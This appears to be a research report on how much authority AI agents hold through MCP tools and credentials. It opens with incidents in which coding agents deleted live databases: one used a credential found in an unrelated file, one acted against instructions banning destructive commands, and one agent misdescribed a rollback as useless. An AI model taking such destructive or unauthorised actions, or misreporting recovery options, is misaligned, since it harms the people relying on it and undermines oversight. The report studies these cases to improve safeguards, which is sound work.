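
Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources according to a written configuration. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the resources it manages. The deletion happened in several steps:

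1. Grigorev wanted to move a small website to AWS. Claude advised keeping it separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no record of the existing platform and began building a second copy.
3. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer.
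4. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude ran "terraform destroy", which removed everything on that list, including the database, the network and the servers.

Claude had told Grigorev that it would use this command, and he let it go ahead because it seemed logical that Terraform should be able to remove any duplicates it had created. A person reading the command could not have seen the danger without knowing which state file was in place.

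The agent worked through Grigorev's command line, evidently with AWS access broad enough to delete the whole platform. The deletion also removed AWS's nightly backups. Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

The deletion would fail Waghmare and Sufi's test for exact restoration, because Grigorev couldn't undo it without help. He got everything back only because AWS had a copy he didn't know about.

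He has since set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage and a nightly test that restores the database and runs a query on it. He also switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, though he notes that someone could still turn it off from the command line. Agents no longer run his Terraform commands. Fortune (2026) quotes him admitting that he "over-relied on the AI agent", and *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with him, emphasizes limiting access over trying to block every dangerous command.

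### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* by PocketOS's founder, Crane. The agent was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data.

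The agent deleted the data using a Railway token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, though a model's later explanation of an action may not describe what led to it.

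Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane complains that Railway's tokens have no scopes. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make this option obvious.

Both have a point. The limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. A token for the test environment would probably have protected the live database, but Crane apparently couldn't have created a token that only managed domains. Railway does offer finer permissions to outside applications that connect on a user's behalf.

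The normal backups disappeared along with the data, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but PocketOS's clients had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those clients rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Railway keeps separate disaster backups in another location, even for customers who haven't set up their own.

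The same deletion would have been reversible on Railway's website, which held deletions for 48 hours. Commands sent directly to Railway's systems took effect immediately, but Railway has since added the delay to deletions made that way too.

### What would have flagged the danger

| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's access | A connection to one database for testing and live use | AWS access that could delete the whole platform | An account-wide token from an unrelated file |
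| Backups | A rollback function, which the agent wrongly described as useless | Nightly copies, deleted with the database | Normal backups unavailable, separate disaster backups intact |
| Recovery | Lemkin restored the data | AWS restored the data after 24 hours | Three-month-old data first, everything later |

The agent that harmed PocketOS sent its command straight to Railway, without using Railway's MCP server. Even a perfect classification of the server's tools, with every destructive one labeled, would have missed the danger. Abdelwahab argues that the server's fixed set of tools prevents an agent from going rogue, but that protection only applies when the agent uses the server.

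Yao and colleagues' rule, which counts every command line as destructive, would have flagged the agents at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. It would also have flagged almost every other coding agent, so the owners couldn't have learned from it that their setups were unusually risky. Amazon's levels would have grouped the deletions with harmless changes under "write".

A better warning would have come from checking whether the agent's access let it delete live data and whether the same access let it delete the backups. In all three cases, the agent could delete live data. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the same access could also delete every backup the owner knew about. The weight for infrastructure access should therefore rise sharply when one credential can destroy both the data and its backups.

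That test depends on facts the owner may not have. Crane didn't know what his token could do, and Grigorev didn't expect his backups to disappear with the database. An assessor would also have to search the agent's computer for credentials nobody meant to give it. Some agents need broad access. An agent that manages servers, for example, has to be able to remove them. For these agents, the practical safeguard is to keep backups somewhere the agent's credentials can't be used.

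In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in an outage of AWS Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending. Amazon blames its employees rather than the agent. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which took the service down for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Kiro normally needs approval from two people to make such changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

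Amazon attributes the outage to a misconfigured role and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions. It told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

The two accounts differ on how much the agent was to blame, but in both, someone had too much access. If Amazon is right that the tool made no difference, this is another reason to measure permissions instead of counting agents or their integrations.

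Two of the three deletions violated explicit instructions, which shows that instructions are a weak safeguard. These cases don't show how often agents delete live data. They became public because they were dramatic or because the people involved chose to write about them.

### Physical tools, demonstrations and everyday use

There is much less evidence on physical equipment. The only measured share comes from *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, which placed four of its 100 servers (4.0%) in a category called device control. Even if the sample were random, that result would be consistent with a true share from about 1% to 10%. The servers came from a GitHub search ranked by popularity, so they may not be representative.

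"Device control" is also a loose term that could cover a phone or a robot. The study's separate classification of tools has no physical category. Its groups include platform operation, web access and terminal execution, so a tool that opens a garage door would be grouped with software that does something similar.

Developers have published tools for several kinds of equipment. Home Assistant, an open-source program for running smart homes, has included an MCP server since early 2025, and the owner chooses which lights, locks and other devices it exposes. Developers have also published servers for robots that use the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robotics software. Stein cites steering drones as an example of what action tools can do. As with payment servers, though, a listing doesn't show that anyone has connected the server to real equipment.

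Demonstrations are stronger evidence of what agents can do, though experts are usually nearby. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University presented Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4. It planned chemical reactions and controlled a robot that measures out liquids, but people still moved the sample plates by hand.

Everyday use is most advanced in the home. Amazon's Alexa+, an assistant built on language models, can switch lights and adjust thermostats for ordinary customers. These actions are mostly low-stakes, although the same kind of assistant may also control a door lock. We can learn little about how an agent would perform every day in a factory from a supervised laboratory demonstration, or about robots from a large number of smart bulbs.

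General-purpose tools make physical reach harder to count because they can let an agent operate equipment without appearing in a search for physical tools. An agent with control of an ordinary computer can operate a laboratory instrument that takes its instructions from that computer, or a heating system that the owner manages through a website.

### When the effect is physical

Backups can't undo physical harm such as an injured hand or a burnt kitchen. An agent can easily return some devices to their earlier state, for example by locking a door again or turning a heater off, but this doesn't undo what happened in the meantime, such as a burglary while the door was open.

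The danger also depends on surroundings that the agent may not be able to observe. The same call to move a robotic arm half a metre to the left is harmless in an empty room but could break someone's arm in a crowded one. Holding an action back, as Atomix and Cordon do with messages, works for starting a machine. It is less useful once the machine is moving, because pausing can also be dangerous, as when a drone stops its motors in mid-air and falls.

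Engineers have long managed such risks with interlocks, which stop a machine from operating in an unsafe state. A microwave oven turns off when someone opens the door, whatever its control panel settings. Other machines have an emergency stop button, a limit on speed or force, or an operator who can take over. If these protections are built into the hardware, a mistaken or hijacked agent can't switch them off with a command.

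The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, shows how much it matters whether protections are built into hardware or software. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that prevented overdoses even when its software failed. The manufacturer left those interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died.

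This history supports the argument that physical tools need no special weight when good hardware limits are in place. An agent connected to a machine with reliable interlocks can probably do less damage than one with a company's cloud password. Most smart-home devices are also too weak to hurt anyone, so a measure that rated every physical tool as dangerous would mostly flag harmless devices such as light switches.

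The argument for weighting physical tools heavily is that interlocks protect only against hazards their designers anticipated. A laboratory robot may keep its arm within safe limits while mixing two chemicals that react violently. Designers may also have assumed that a trained operator would be watching, whereas an agent can start the machine when nobody is there. Physical tools are also rare, so a simple average would hide them. Even if all four device-control servers could cause a serious injury, they would make up only 4% of an unweighted total.

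Weighting the whole category would create a different problem. If each of those four servers counted 25 times as much as an ordinary one, they would contribute 100 of 196 points, just over half the total. Adding or removing a single server for smart bulbs would noticeably change the result. A better measure would weight each machine by the worst harm its hardware still allows, and count a human operator as a safeguard only if that person is present and can stop the machine in time.

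## What authority do the credentials carry?

The token used to delete PocketOS's database allowed far more than its owner thought, so a measure of agents' reach has to cover credentials as well as tools. The standard way to give an agent access to an online account is OAuth, which lets a program act on a person's account at another service without learning the password. The authority this grants depends on which scopes, or permissions, the service offers, which ones the user approves and who obtains the token.

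### From the consent screen to the checked request

Suppose a user wants an agent to read files through a remote MCP server. Under the current rules from Model Context Protocol, access works as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server rejects it with an error that names the scope it needs, such as "files:read", and directs the client to the authorization server that issues its tokens.
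2. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The user logs in there, sees the requested permissions and approves them.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code. The client exchanges the code for a token, and proves in the process that it is the program that made the original request.
4. The client attaches the token to every later request. The server checks that the token is still valid, that the authorization server issued it for this particular server, and that its scopes cover the operation.

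The server may also hold a second credential, for another company's service. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this arrangement on 81 of the 119 OAuth servers they tested.

Many servers use a fixed key or a password instead, because either is much easier to set up:

| | OAuth token | Fixed key | Password |
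|---|---|---|---|
| What it permits | The scopes the user approved | Whatever the service attached to the key, often everything | Everything the account can do |
| How long it lasts | Usually a limited time, though the client may be able to renew it | Often until someone cancels it | Until someone changes it |
| How the user withdraws it | By disconnecting one app | By cancelling the key, which stops every program that uses it | By changing the password everywhere |

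A fixed key can have narrow permissions if the service allows it. GitHub, for example, lets users separate access to public repositories from access to private ones. But Zhang, Feng and colleagues report in *An Empirical Study of Privilege Usage in Large Language Model MCP Servers* that many users find this tedious and create a long-lived key for everything. Passwords are worse because servers often store them as plain text.

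OAuth access can also last a long time. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) reports that most providers end an app's access only after the app has not used the data for six months, and that a few never end it.

### Three mailbox tools and a broader token

Besides the server's tools and the credential, the host also limits what an agent can do in ordinary use:

ordinary reach = T ∩ A(F) ∩ H

T is the set of operations the tools offer, A(F) is the authority of the granted scopes, as defined earlier, and H is the set of operations the host lets the agent call. Removing an operation from any of the three sets blocks it.

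Suppose a server has three tools, "list folders", "search messages" and "read message", but holds a token that permits both reading and writing. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) explains that Microsoft's names for such permissions usually give the resource and then the operation. The server needs only "Mail.Read" but has "Mail.ReadWrite". Sending is a separate operation, so this token doesn't permit it.

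| Who is acting | Route to the mailbox | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, working normally or hijacked | The three tools | Read messages |
| The agent, after the developer adds a delete tool | Four tools | Read and delete messages, with no new consent |
| A thief with the client's token for the server | The server's tools | Read messages |
| A thief with the server's token for the mail service | Direct commands | Read, create, change and delete messages |

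The two thefts have different results because MCP servers must reject tokens issued for any other service. The client's token is useless at the mail service. The server's own token works there and allows everything its scopes permit, regardless of which tools the server offers. Most OAuth tokens are "bearer" tokens, which anyone who has them can use. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that the service can't tell a thief's request from a legitimate one.

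A read-only token would stop the thief from deleting anything, but the thief could still read every message. Tech Newsday's *Non-admin consent in Entra ID opens door to email compromise* (2026) describes attackers who persuade employees to approve an app, sometimes one branded like ChatGPT, and then use that permission to read the employees' email without stealing a password.

A scope's name doesn't always show how many accounts it covers. Microsoft distinguishes delegated permissions, which let an app do only what the signed-in user could do, from application permissions, which apply across an organization whether or not anyone is signed in. Longo and colleagues found a holiday-booking app, Vacation Tracker, that held "Calendars.ReadWrite" as an application permission. It could change every calendar in the organization, whereas the delegated version would let it change only calendars the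 user could already edit.

The formula for ordinary reach also holds only if the agent can't access the credential directly. An agent with a command line may be able to read the token from a file and send its own commands to the service, as happened at PocketOS. The agent can then do anything the token authorizes, as could someone who stole it.

### How much permission apps request

The best evidence on scopes comes from apps that connect to Google and Microsoft accounts, although most of these apps aren't agents. Li, Tian and Jin installed 62 apps from Google's Workspace Marketplace by hand. They chose popular and obscure apps across all categories, and stopped when ten in a row had requested no new kind of data. Two of the researchers independently judged from each app's description what data it needed, then resolved their disagreements. They concluded that 50 of the 62 apps (81%) requested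 more data than they needed.

Developers can't avoid much of this excess. An app that only needs flight confirmations has to request access to every email, because Gmail offers no narrower scope that would work. The 81% therefore measures the apps against a narrower level of access that Google's scopes often don't let them request. It may also include some apps that need the extra data for a function their descriptions don't mention.

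Longo and colleagues found 8,232 Microsoft 365 add-ins but could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069 apps. These apps requested between one and 32 permissions each. The researchers grouped the apps into 24 topics by their descriptions and looked for permissions that were unusual within a topic, rather than judging what each app needed. Three detection methods all flagged the same 139 apps (13%).

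Some of the flagged permissions are powerful. The project-management app monday.com requested permission to change how every user in an organization proves their identity when logging in. Officely, a desk-booking app, requested permission to delete any chat message in the organization.

But an unusual permission isn't necessarily excessive. The researchers inspected eight flagged apps and judged the permissions excessive or hard to justify in six, though their notes on the individual apps clearly support this for only four. Two of the others stood out because they limited their access to a single team or chat, which is good practice but rare.

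The method also misses excess permissions that a whole category of apps shares. Two notification apps, HubSpot and Applauz, requested permission to read Teams conversations. A language model judged these requests out of line with the apps' descriptions, but the detectors passed both apps because many other notification apps request the same permission. The 13% measures how far apps differ from their peers, so it is not a lower estimate of the problem that Li, Tian and Jin measured at 81%.

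### Privileged functions in the code

Studies of MCP servers have mostly examined source code instead of scopes. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned 2,562 MCP applications for calls to four kinds of sensitive function:

| Kind of function | Example | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Opening a connection | 1,438 | 56% |
| System | Starting another program | 1,237 | 48% |
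| File | Writing to a file | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | Loading outside code into memory | 25 | 1% |

The scan's numbers show what developers wrote their programs to do, not how many permissions users granted. For example, a server that looks up the weather needs a network function but may not need access to anyone's account, and a local server can usually call file and system functions without a token. An attacker who took over a local server might be able to make it do much more than its developers wrote it to do.

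Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at a smaller sample, 200 servers drawn at random from 1,609 open-source servers with more than 20 GitHub stars. For each tool, they traced which outside functions its code could call. They used a language model to pick out the privileged ones and checked its answers by hand. The servers averaged 40.74 privileged calls each.

That average is less alarming than it seems, partly because one AWS server contains more than 2,000 of the calls. Without that server, the average falls to about 31. In addition, 40.16% of all calls only fetch public material from the internet, such as search results. The more dangerous calls are less common, with 11.07% running commands or handling local files and 10.82% changing data on remote services.

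The researchers also found an average of 2.79 privileged calls per tool. They take this as a sign that many tools violate least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. The average is weak evidence, because a tool that finds a customer's record and then updates it needs at least two calls to do one job.

In the study's summary, the researchers also report that 52% of privilege checks rely on tokens or passwords. According to the paper's chart, this is a share of servers, since 95 of the 200 use fixed tokens and nine use passwords. The researchers are right that such credentials are often too broad, but they didn't measure what each one permits.

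### Who can call the server, and what the server can call

Zhou and colleagues studied how clients prove their identity to a server, whereas Zhang and colleagues studied how a server gets permission to use the services behind it. Zhou and colleagues looked for remote servers with two search engines that index internet-connected machines, then sent each of 28,715 candidates an opening MCP message. They confirmed 7,973 live servers, and a manual check of 100 found one false positive.

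| Method | Client to server (Zhou and colleagues, 7,973 remote servers) | Server to outside service (Zhang and colleagues, 200 open-source servers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.55% | 42.5% |
| Fixed token or key | 29.00% | 47.5% |
| Password | No separate figure | 4.5% |
| OAuth | 30.45% | 3.0% |
| Other | No separate figure | 2.5% |

The two figures for "none" are similar only by coincidence. In the code study, "none" means the server relies on the user to approve each call, which is common for servers that work with files and programs on the user's own computer. In the study of live servers, it means anyone on the internet can call the tools.

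That is harmless if the tools only offer public data. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one exposed more than 5,000 records from a company's internal customer database, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

An open server is dangerous when it holds a powerful credential of its own, because a stranger with no token can use that credential's authority through the server's tools. The 40.55% figure doesn't measure how often this happens, because it covers open servers regardless of what they can reach.

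A login requirement doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues found 325 security flaws in the 119 OAuth servers they tested, with at least one in every server. Many of these flaws could lead to leaked data or a stolen account. The sample probably isn't typical, because the researchers had to exclude 316 other servers due to strict corporate access controls, and those may well be better protected. Narrow scopes limit the damage from such flaws but don't stop someone from exploiting them.

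### Excess measured against a task

An agent can also do more than its task requires, using permissions that are reasonable for some other task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a particular job. One real skill charts the user's focused work sessions, but it also includes instructions to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the computer's network settings and command history.

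Wu and colleagues count an action as excessive if the user's request doesn't authorize it or if the task succeeds without it:

excessive = not authorized, or unnecessary

To apply this test, their software generates realistic requests for a skill and runs each one with and without the suspicious action. A language model then judges whether the run without the action still did what the user wanted. Of 68,312 skills, 6,590 (9.6%) took at least one excessive action. The researchers checked a sample by hand and estimate that 94.16% of the findings are correct.

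This is the only one of these studies that compares behaviour with a specific request, but it does not measure scopes. A skill may have access to the whole computer and never overstep the request. When a skill does overstep, it may be using a permission the user granted for good reason.

An action that is excessive for one request may be essential for another, so deleting excessive actions can break legitimate tasks. After Wu and colleagues deleted them, only 144 of 249 such tasks (57.83%) still worked. When they instead added conditions that allowed each action only if the request required it, all 249 tasks worked, and the number of excessive actions fell by 88.56%. Some excessive actions remained, partly because many of the conditions are written instructions, which an agent can overlook.

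### Asking for scopes as the agent needs them

One remedy for broad tokens is to start with a narrow one and add scopes later, which MCP supports through "step-up authorization". Suppose the mailbox agent starts with permission to read, and the user later asks it to delete old newsletters. The server rejects the delete request with an error that names the missing scope. The client then sends the user back to the consent screen, gets a new token and tries again.

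A user who never asks the agent to delete anything never grants that permission. The extra consent screen also gives the user a chance to notice a hijacked agent that unexpectedly requests permission to delete mail.

The main drawback is interruption. An agent working overnight may have to wait for someone to approve a scope. To reduce approval requests, the Model Context Protocol recommends that servers request every scope an operation needs at once and that clients limit their retries.

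The method can fail in other ways too. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a client that requested only the newest scope each time and lost the earlier ones. A client like this gains permission to write, finds it can no longer read, asks to read again and loses permission to write, and so on forever. The July 2026 revision of MCP fixes this by telling clients to request the old and new scopes together:

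new request = scopes requested before ∪ scopes needed now

A drawback is that this approach adds scopes but has no matching step for removing them. After a few months of varied work, an agent may hold almost as much authority as if it had asked for everything on the first day. Expiry dates and regular reviews would help, but they would add even more consent screens.

Step-up authorization also can't make a scope narrower than the service allows. Li, Tian and Jin propose filtering the data on the user's phone or computer, so that a travel app, for example, receives only flight confirmation emails. In their study of 100 people, users were 56% to 78% less likely to refuse these narrower requests than the usual broad ones. But users have to install the filter, developers have to support it, and the filter still needs broad access to the mailbox. It also protects nothing unless the device is trustworthy.

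Employers can also take the decision away from individual users. Microsoft announced a stricter default policy for apps that request access to email and contacts, which it planned to roll out in June and July 2026. The change gives administrators more control, but employees may have to wait for approval before they can use a new app.

### Tying permission to one task

Even a narrow scope usually permits a type of operation rather than one particular use of it. If a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the bank can offer permission to make transfers, but an ordinary scope doesn't specify the amount or the recipient. Payment systems such as AP2 already add such limits. Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, a more general system in which the task defines what the agent may do.

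They argue that adding ever finer scopes can't solve the problem. There are too many combinations of amounts and recipients, and some amounts aren't known in advance. Their example is a request to pay a quarter of the user's balance at Citi from an account at Chase:

1. The user reviews the task and submits it.
2. Chase's server uses a language model to translate the task into the call it should expect, which is a transfer to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four.
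3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 with a digital signature, so the agent can't alter the number.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $100, and Chase checks this against the expected call.

Chase lets the agent send $100 to Citi. If the agent tries to send $101 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first. The permission ends when the task is finished, so a hijacked agent can't use it for something else the next day.

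In the researchers' tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 improper calls, including ones that changed an amount, switched to a different tool or skipped a condition such as a budget limit. Twenty-six of the legitimate tasks needed at least five calls, and users did not have to approve each call. The researchers wrote the improper calls and assumed that every task was unambiguous, so a perfect score on real requests is unlikely.

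The system has considerable practical drawbacks. Every service has to adopt it and run a language model that translates tasks correctly. Each service also has to see the task, so a bank could learn why the user wants to make a payment. Users must review every task carefully before submitting it, and a vague request such as "sort out my bills" gives the services little to check against. The researchers expect that a wrong translation will usually lead to an unnecessary question to the user, because the system refuses anything unexpected.

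PAuth is probably worth this effort for payments and deletions, but excessive for a weather lookup. It would make the scope a much less informative measure of reach, since the agent's authority would depend on the tasks the user submits.

### Who could report the real grants

Outsiders often can't see what permissions an app requests, let alone which ones users have granted. Longo and colleagues compared three ways to install the same Wikipedia app for Microsoft products, and only one gave any information about permissions. To learn more, they set up a test organization and had a program install apps, but it succeeded for only 432 apps.

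Even a complete list of requests wouldn't show how many people approved them, for which accounts, or whether the access is still active. The organizations that run the accounts have much of this information. The researchers' university, whose system has more than 35,000 users, gave them an anonymized export of 285 installed apps with the permissions each one held. Red Canary, a security company, shows that Microsoft's audit log also records when someone consents to an app and when the app is added to the organization's system. In its case study involving a ChatGPT app, investigators used these records to help establish whether the app came from OpenAI and whether the organization had approved it.

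| Who | What they could report | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| An organization's administrators | Every app connected to its accounts and the scopes each one holds | Other organizations and employees' personal accounts |
| Services such as Google or Microsoft | Grants across all their customers | Grants at other services |
| Companies that run hosts, such as Anthropic or OpenAI | Which integrations their users connect | The credentials that servers hold for the services behind them |
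| Operators of remote servers | The credentials their servers hold and the tools they offer | Everything outside their own servers |

Organizations that hold records of grants would not want to publish individual ones, because that would expose customers' business and give attackers a list of targets. They could publish totals, such as the number of active grants for each scope, the share that permit writing, and the share unused for three months. Services are in the best position to do this because they issue and check the tokens.

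Fixed keys would still be a problem for such a report, because a service can record what each key permits but may have no way to tell whether an agent or an ordinary script is using it. Local servers that work only with files on the user's computer may need no key, so no outside service has a record of their access.

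## What does sorting servers by domain reveal about the stakes?

Sorting tools by field shows where developers expect agents to work, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a particular tool could do. The field could still serve as a rough guide to the stakes because a server's public listing usually shows it, whereas outsiders can rarely see which permissions an agent holds. For example, a tool that deletes records seems more dangerous in a hospital than in a recipe collection.

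### Three ways to sort a tool

Marketplaces, the websites that list MCP servers, sort them into broad categories such as "Communication". Each marketplace has its own categories and applies them to whole servers. The categories describe a server's subject fairly well, since Stein found that 84% of servers have tools from only one field. But the label "Communication" doesn't show whether a server can read, send or delete messages, and nobody seems to have checked how accurate the labels are.

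Stein instead matches each tool to the human task it most resembles. The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which describes 18,796 of them. That is too many for a language model to consider at once, so Stein grouped them by wording into 400 clusters and assigned each cluster to one of 12 broad domains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorts each tool in three steps:

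1. It picks a domain, such as healthcare or information technology.
2. It picks a cluster within that domain, from about 33 on average.
3. It picks a single task within that cluster, from about 47 on average.

The model therefore considers about 92 options for each tool. If it picks the wrong domain in step 1, it cannot correct the mistake later.

Tang and colleagues derived most of their categories from the tools themselves. Their map of MCP tools, MCPacific, is a tree. It starts with 18 domains, which the researchers made by merging the marketplaces' categories, and then branches as follows:

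1. A language model examines a sample of the tools in a domain and proposes a way to divide them, such as by the service they connect to.
2. The model sorts a fresh sample into the proposed categories.
3. If more than 5% of that sample fits nowhere or fits only doubtfully, the model revises the categories and tries again, up to three times. Large groups have to meet a stricter limit.
4. The process repeats within each category until the remaining tools all perform the same operation on the same kind of resource.

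These final groups are the 58,915 capabilities. Tang and colleagues built the tree mainly from 75,365 tools. To place the rest, a program compared each tool's wording with that of the categories, and the language model classified the unclear cases.

### How well the sorting works

| Method | What it labels | Categories | Accuracy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace categories | Whole servers | Different on each marketplace | None known |
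| Occupational tasks | Each tool | 12 domains | People chose the same domain as the model for 74% of tools |
| MCPacific | Each tool | 58,915 capabilities | 87% of a sample belonged in their capability |

MCPacific's check was easier to pass than Stein's, which may be why MCPacific seems more accurate despite having far more categories. Stein's labellers chose a domain without seeing the model's answer, while Tang and colleagues' judge, another language model, was given the capability MCPacific had chosen and checked whether the tool belonged there. Accepting a plausible label is easier than independently choosing the same one. The 87% also excludes the roughly 10% of eligible tools that MCPacific didn't assign to a capability.

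Most of the tools are in one domain, so Stein's 74% is less impressive than it sounds. Always answering "information technology" would match the model on about 67% of a random sample. Agreement among the labellers (kappa) was 0.57 for individual tools and only 0.32 for whole servers. Stein warns that the clusters and tasks below the 12 domains are even less reliable, with two language models agreeing less than 70% of the time.

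In many of MCPacific's errors, the tool acts on the right resource but performs a different operation. This hardly matters to someone browsing for a tool, but it can matter a great deal when measuring consequences. Tang and colleagues note that a program that compares wording finds the tools for creating and deleting an issue (an entry in a list of software problems) very similar, even though one adds a record and the other destroys it.

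### Why one study finds 67% and another 15%

Stein puts 67% of tools in software and IT. Tang and colleagues put 15.0% in software development and 11.3% in infrastructure, and conclude that MCP has outgrown software development. The two studies used different categories and different collections of tools, so either could explain the gap. Two other studies help to separate the causes:

| Study | Collection | Type of category | Share in software or computing |
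|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | GitHub and Smithery | Occupational | 67% of tools, 68% of servers |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* | Popular GitHub projects | Type of application | 29.0% of servers |
| Cohere | Seven directories | Occupational | Most of the tools that match an occupation |
| Tang and colleagues | 17 marketplaces | Function | 15.0% of tools, or 26.3% with infrastructure |

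A domain's share of servers depends partly on how broadly the domain is defined. Stein's IT domain covers designing, implementing and maintaining IT systems of every kind, and it includes clusters of search and security servers. MCPacific has separate domains for security, data, the web, artificial intelligence and productivity. The GitHub study also separates data management (17.0% of servers) and web servers (12.0%) from developer tools (29.0%). Together, these three categories make up 58%, not far below Stein's 68%.

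Cohere's result supports the same explanation. Like Tang and colleagues, Cohere drew its collection from public directories, but it used occupational tasks, as Stein did, and computing again accounted for the majority. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the GitHub study covers only 100 servers and Cohere's majority is based only on the small fraction of tools that passed its strict test.

Differences in domain boundaries may not explain the whole gap. To cover 67% of Tang and colleagues' collection, Stein's IT domain would have to include about 55% of the tools outside software development and infrastructure. The other technical domains probably don't contain that many, because the remaining tools also cover business, finance, media, healthcare and education. The model might have classified many general tools from those fields as IT, since a tool that searches files resembles a computing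 task more than a medical one.

The collections probably account for some of the difference too. Stein's collection ends in February 2026, when software developers were still the main audience for MCP, and its GitHub search required at least one star, a mark of approval from another user. Tang and colleagues' collection is more recent, has no star requirement and includes six Chinese marketplaces. Measuring how much each cause contributes would require sorting the same tools by both methods.

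A domain's share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which categories the study used and whether it counted tools or measured their use. In Stein's data, servers that mainly offer software and IT tools account for 90% of downloads, so downloads are more concentrated in this domain than published tools are.

### From occupations to stakes

Stein uses the occupational match to estimate how consequential each tool is. Every task in the database belongs to an occupation, and every occupation has a score for the impact of its workers' decisions. A tool gets the score of the occupation it supports.

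The scores come from O*NET's *Work Context Questionnaire*, in which workers rate, from 1 to 5, the effects their decisions usually have on other people or on their employer's image, reputation or finances.

The formula in O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* converts an occupation's average rating to a score between 0 and 100:

score = (rating − 1) / (5 − 1) × 100

A rating of 3 becomes 50, and a rating of 4 becomes 75. Stein uses these two points to divide tools by stakes:

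| Stakes | Score | Stein's examples of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 50 | Testing software, grading students in bulk |
| Medium | 50–75 | Building websites, managing a company's business software |
| High | Above 75 | Trading on financial markets, managing permissions and sending email in Google Workspace |

Stein finds that action tools are mostly for medium-stakes work, such as running computer systems, and that few are for low- or high-stakes work. The main exception is finance, where high-stakes occupations have many more action tools than the overall pattern predicts. This fits the rapid growth in payment servers. Stein finds few high-stakes servers from registered companies outside finance, though the full collection includes some for managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and drafting legal documents.

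The size of the financial group depends on the classification used. Stein's domain for business management, finance and customer service contains 18% of tools but accounts for only 5% of server downloads. Under the standard US occupational groups, business and financial operations make up 5% of tools and sales 10%.

Stein also tested whether an occupation's stakes predict how many action tools developers have published for it. In the fitted curve, the stakes score accounts for about 3% of the variation between occupations (R² ≈ 0.03). A relationship this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.015), but it is far too weak to be useful for prediction and is little evidence that developers avoid consequential work.

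The test leaves out occupations with no tools, nearly all of which involve little computer work. If many of these occupations have high scores, including them could show tools clustering more strongly in lower-stakes work. That pattern would still reflect which jobs people do on a computer, and need not mean that developers are cautious.

### What the scores measure

The scores themselves are a bigger problem. Singulariki's *Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results*, a compilation of the survey's ratings from June 2026, gives these averages. The last two columns apply the formula and Stein's cut-offs:

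| Occupation | Rating | Score | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors | 4.99 | 100 | High |
| Bicycle repairers | 4.79 | 95 | High |
| Chief executives | 4.75 | 94 | High |
| Average of 894 occupations | 3.78 | 70 | Medium |
| Word processors and typists | 2.72 | 43 | Low |
| Software developers | 2.55 | 39 | Low |

Bicycle repairers rate the importance of their decisions slightly higher than chief executives do. According to O*NET's *Bicycle Repairers*, 82% said their decisions have "very important results". That is reasonable, because a badly fitted brake can injure a customer. But a repairer's mistake usually affects one rider, while a chief executive's can affect thousands of employees. The survey measures how important workers consider their decisions, not how many people or how much money those decisions affect.

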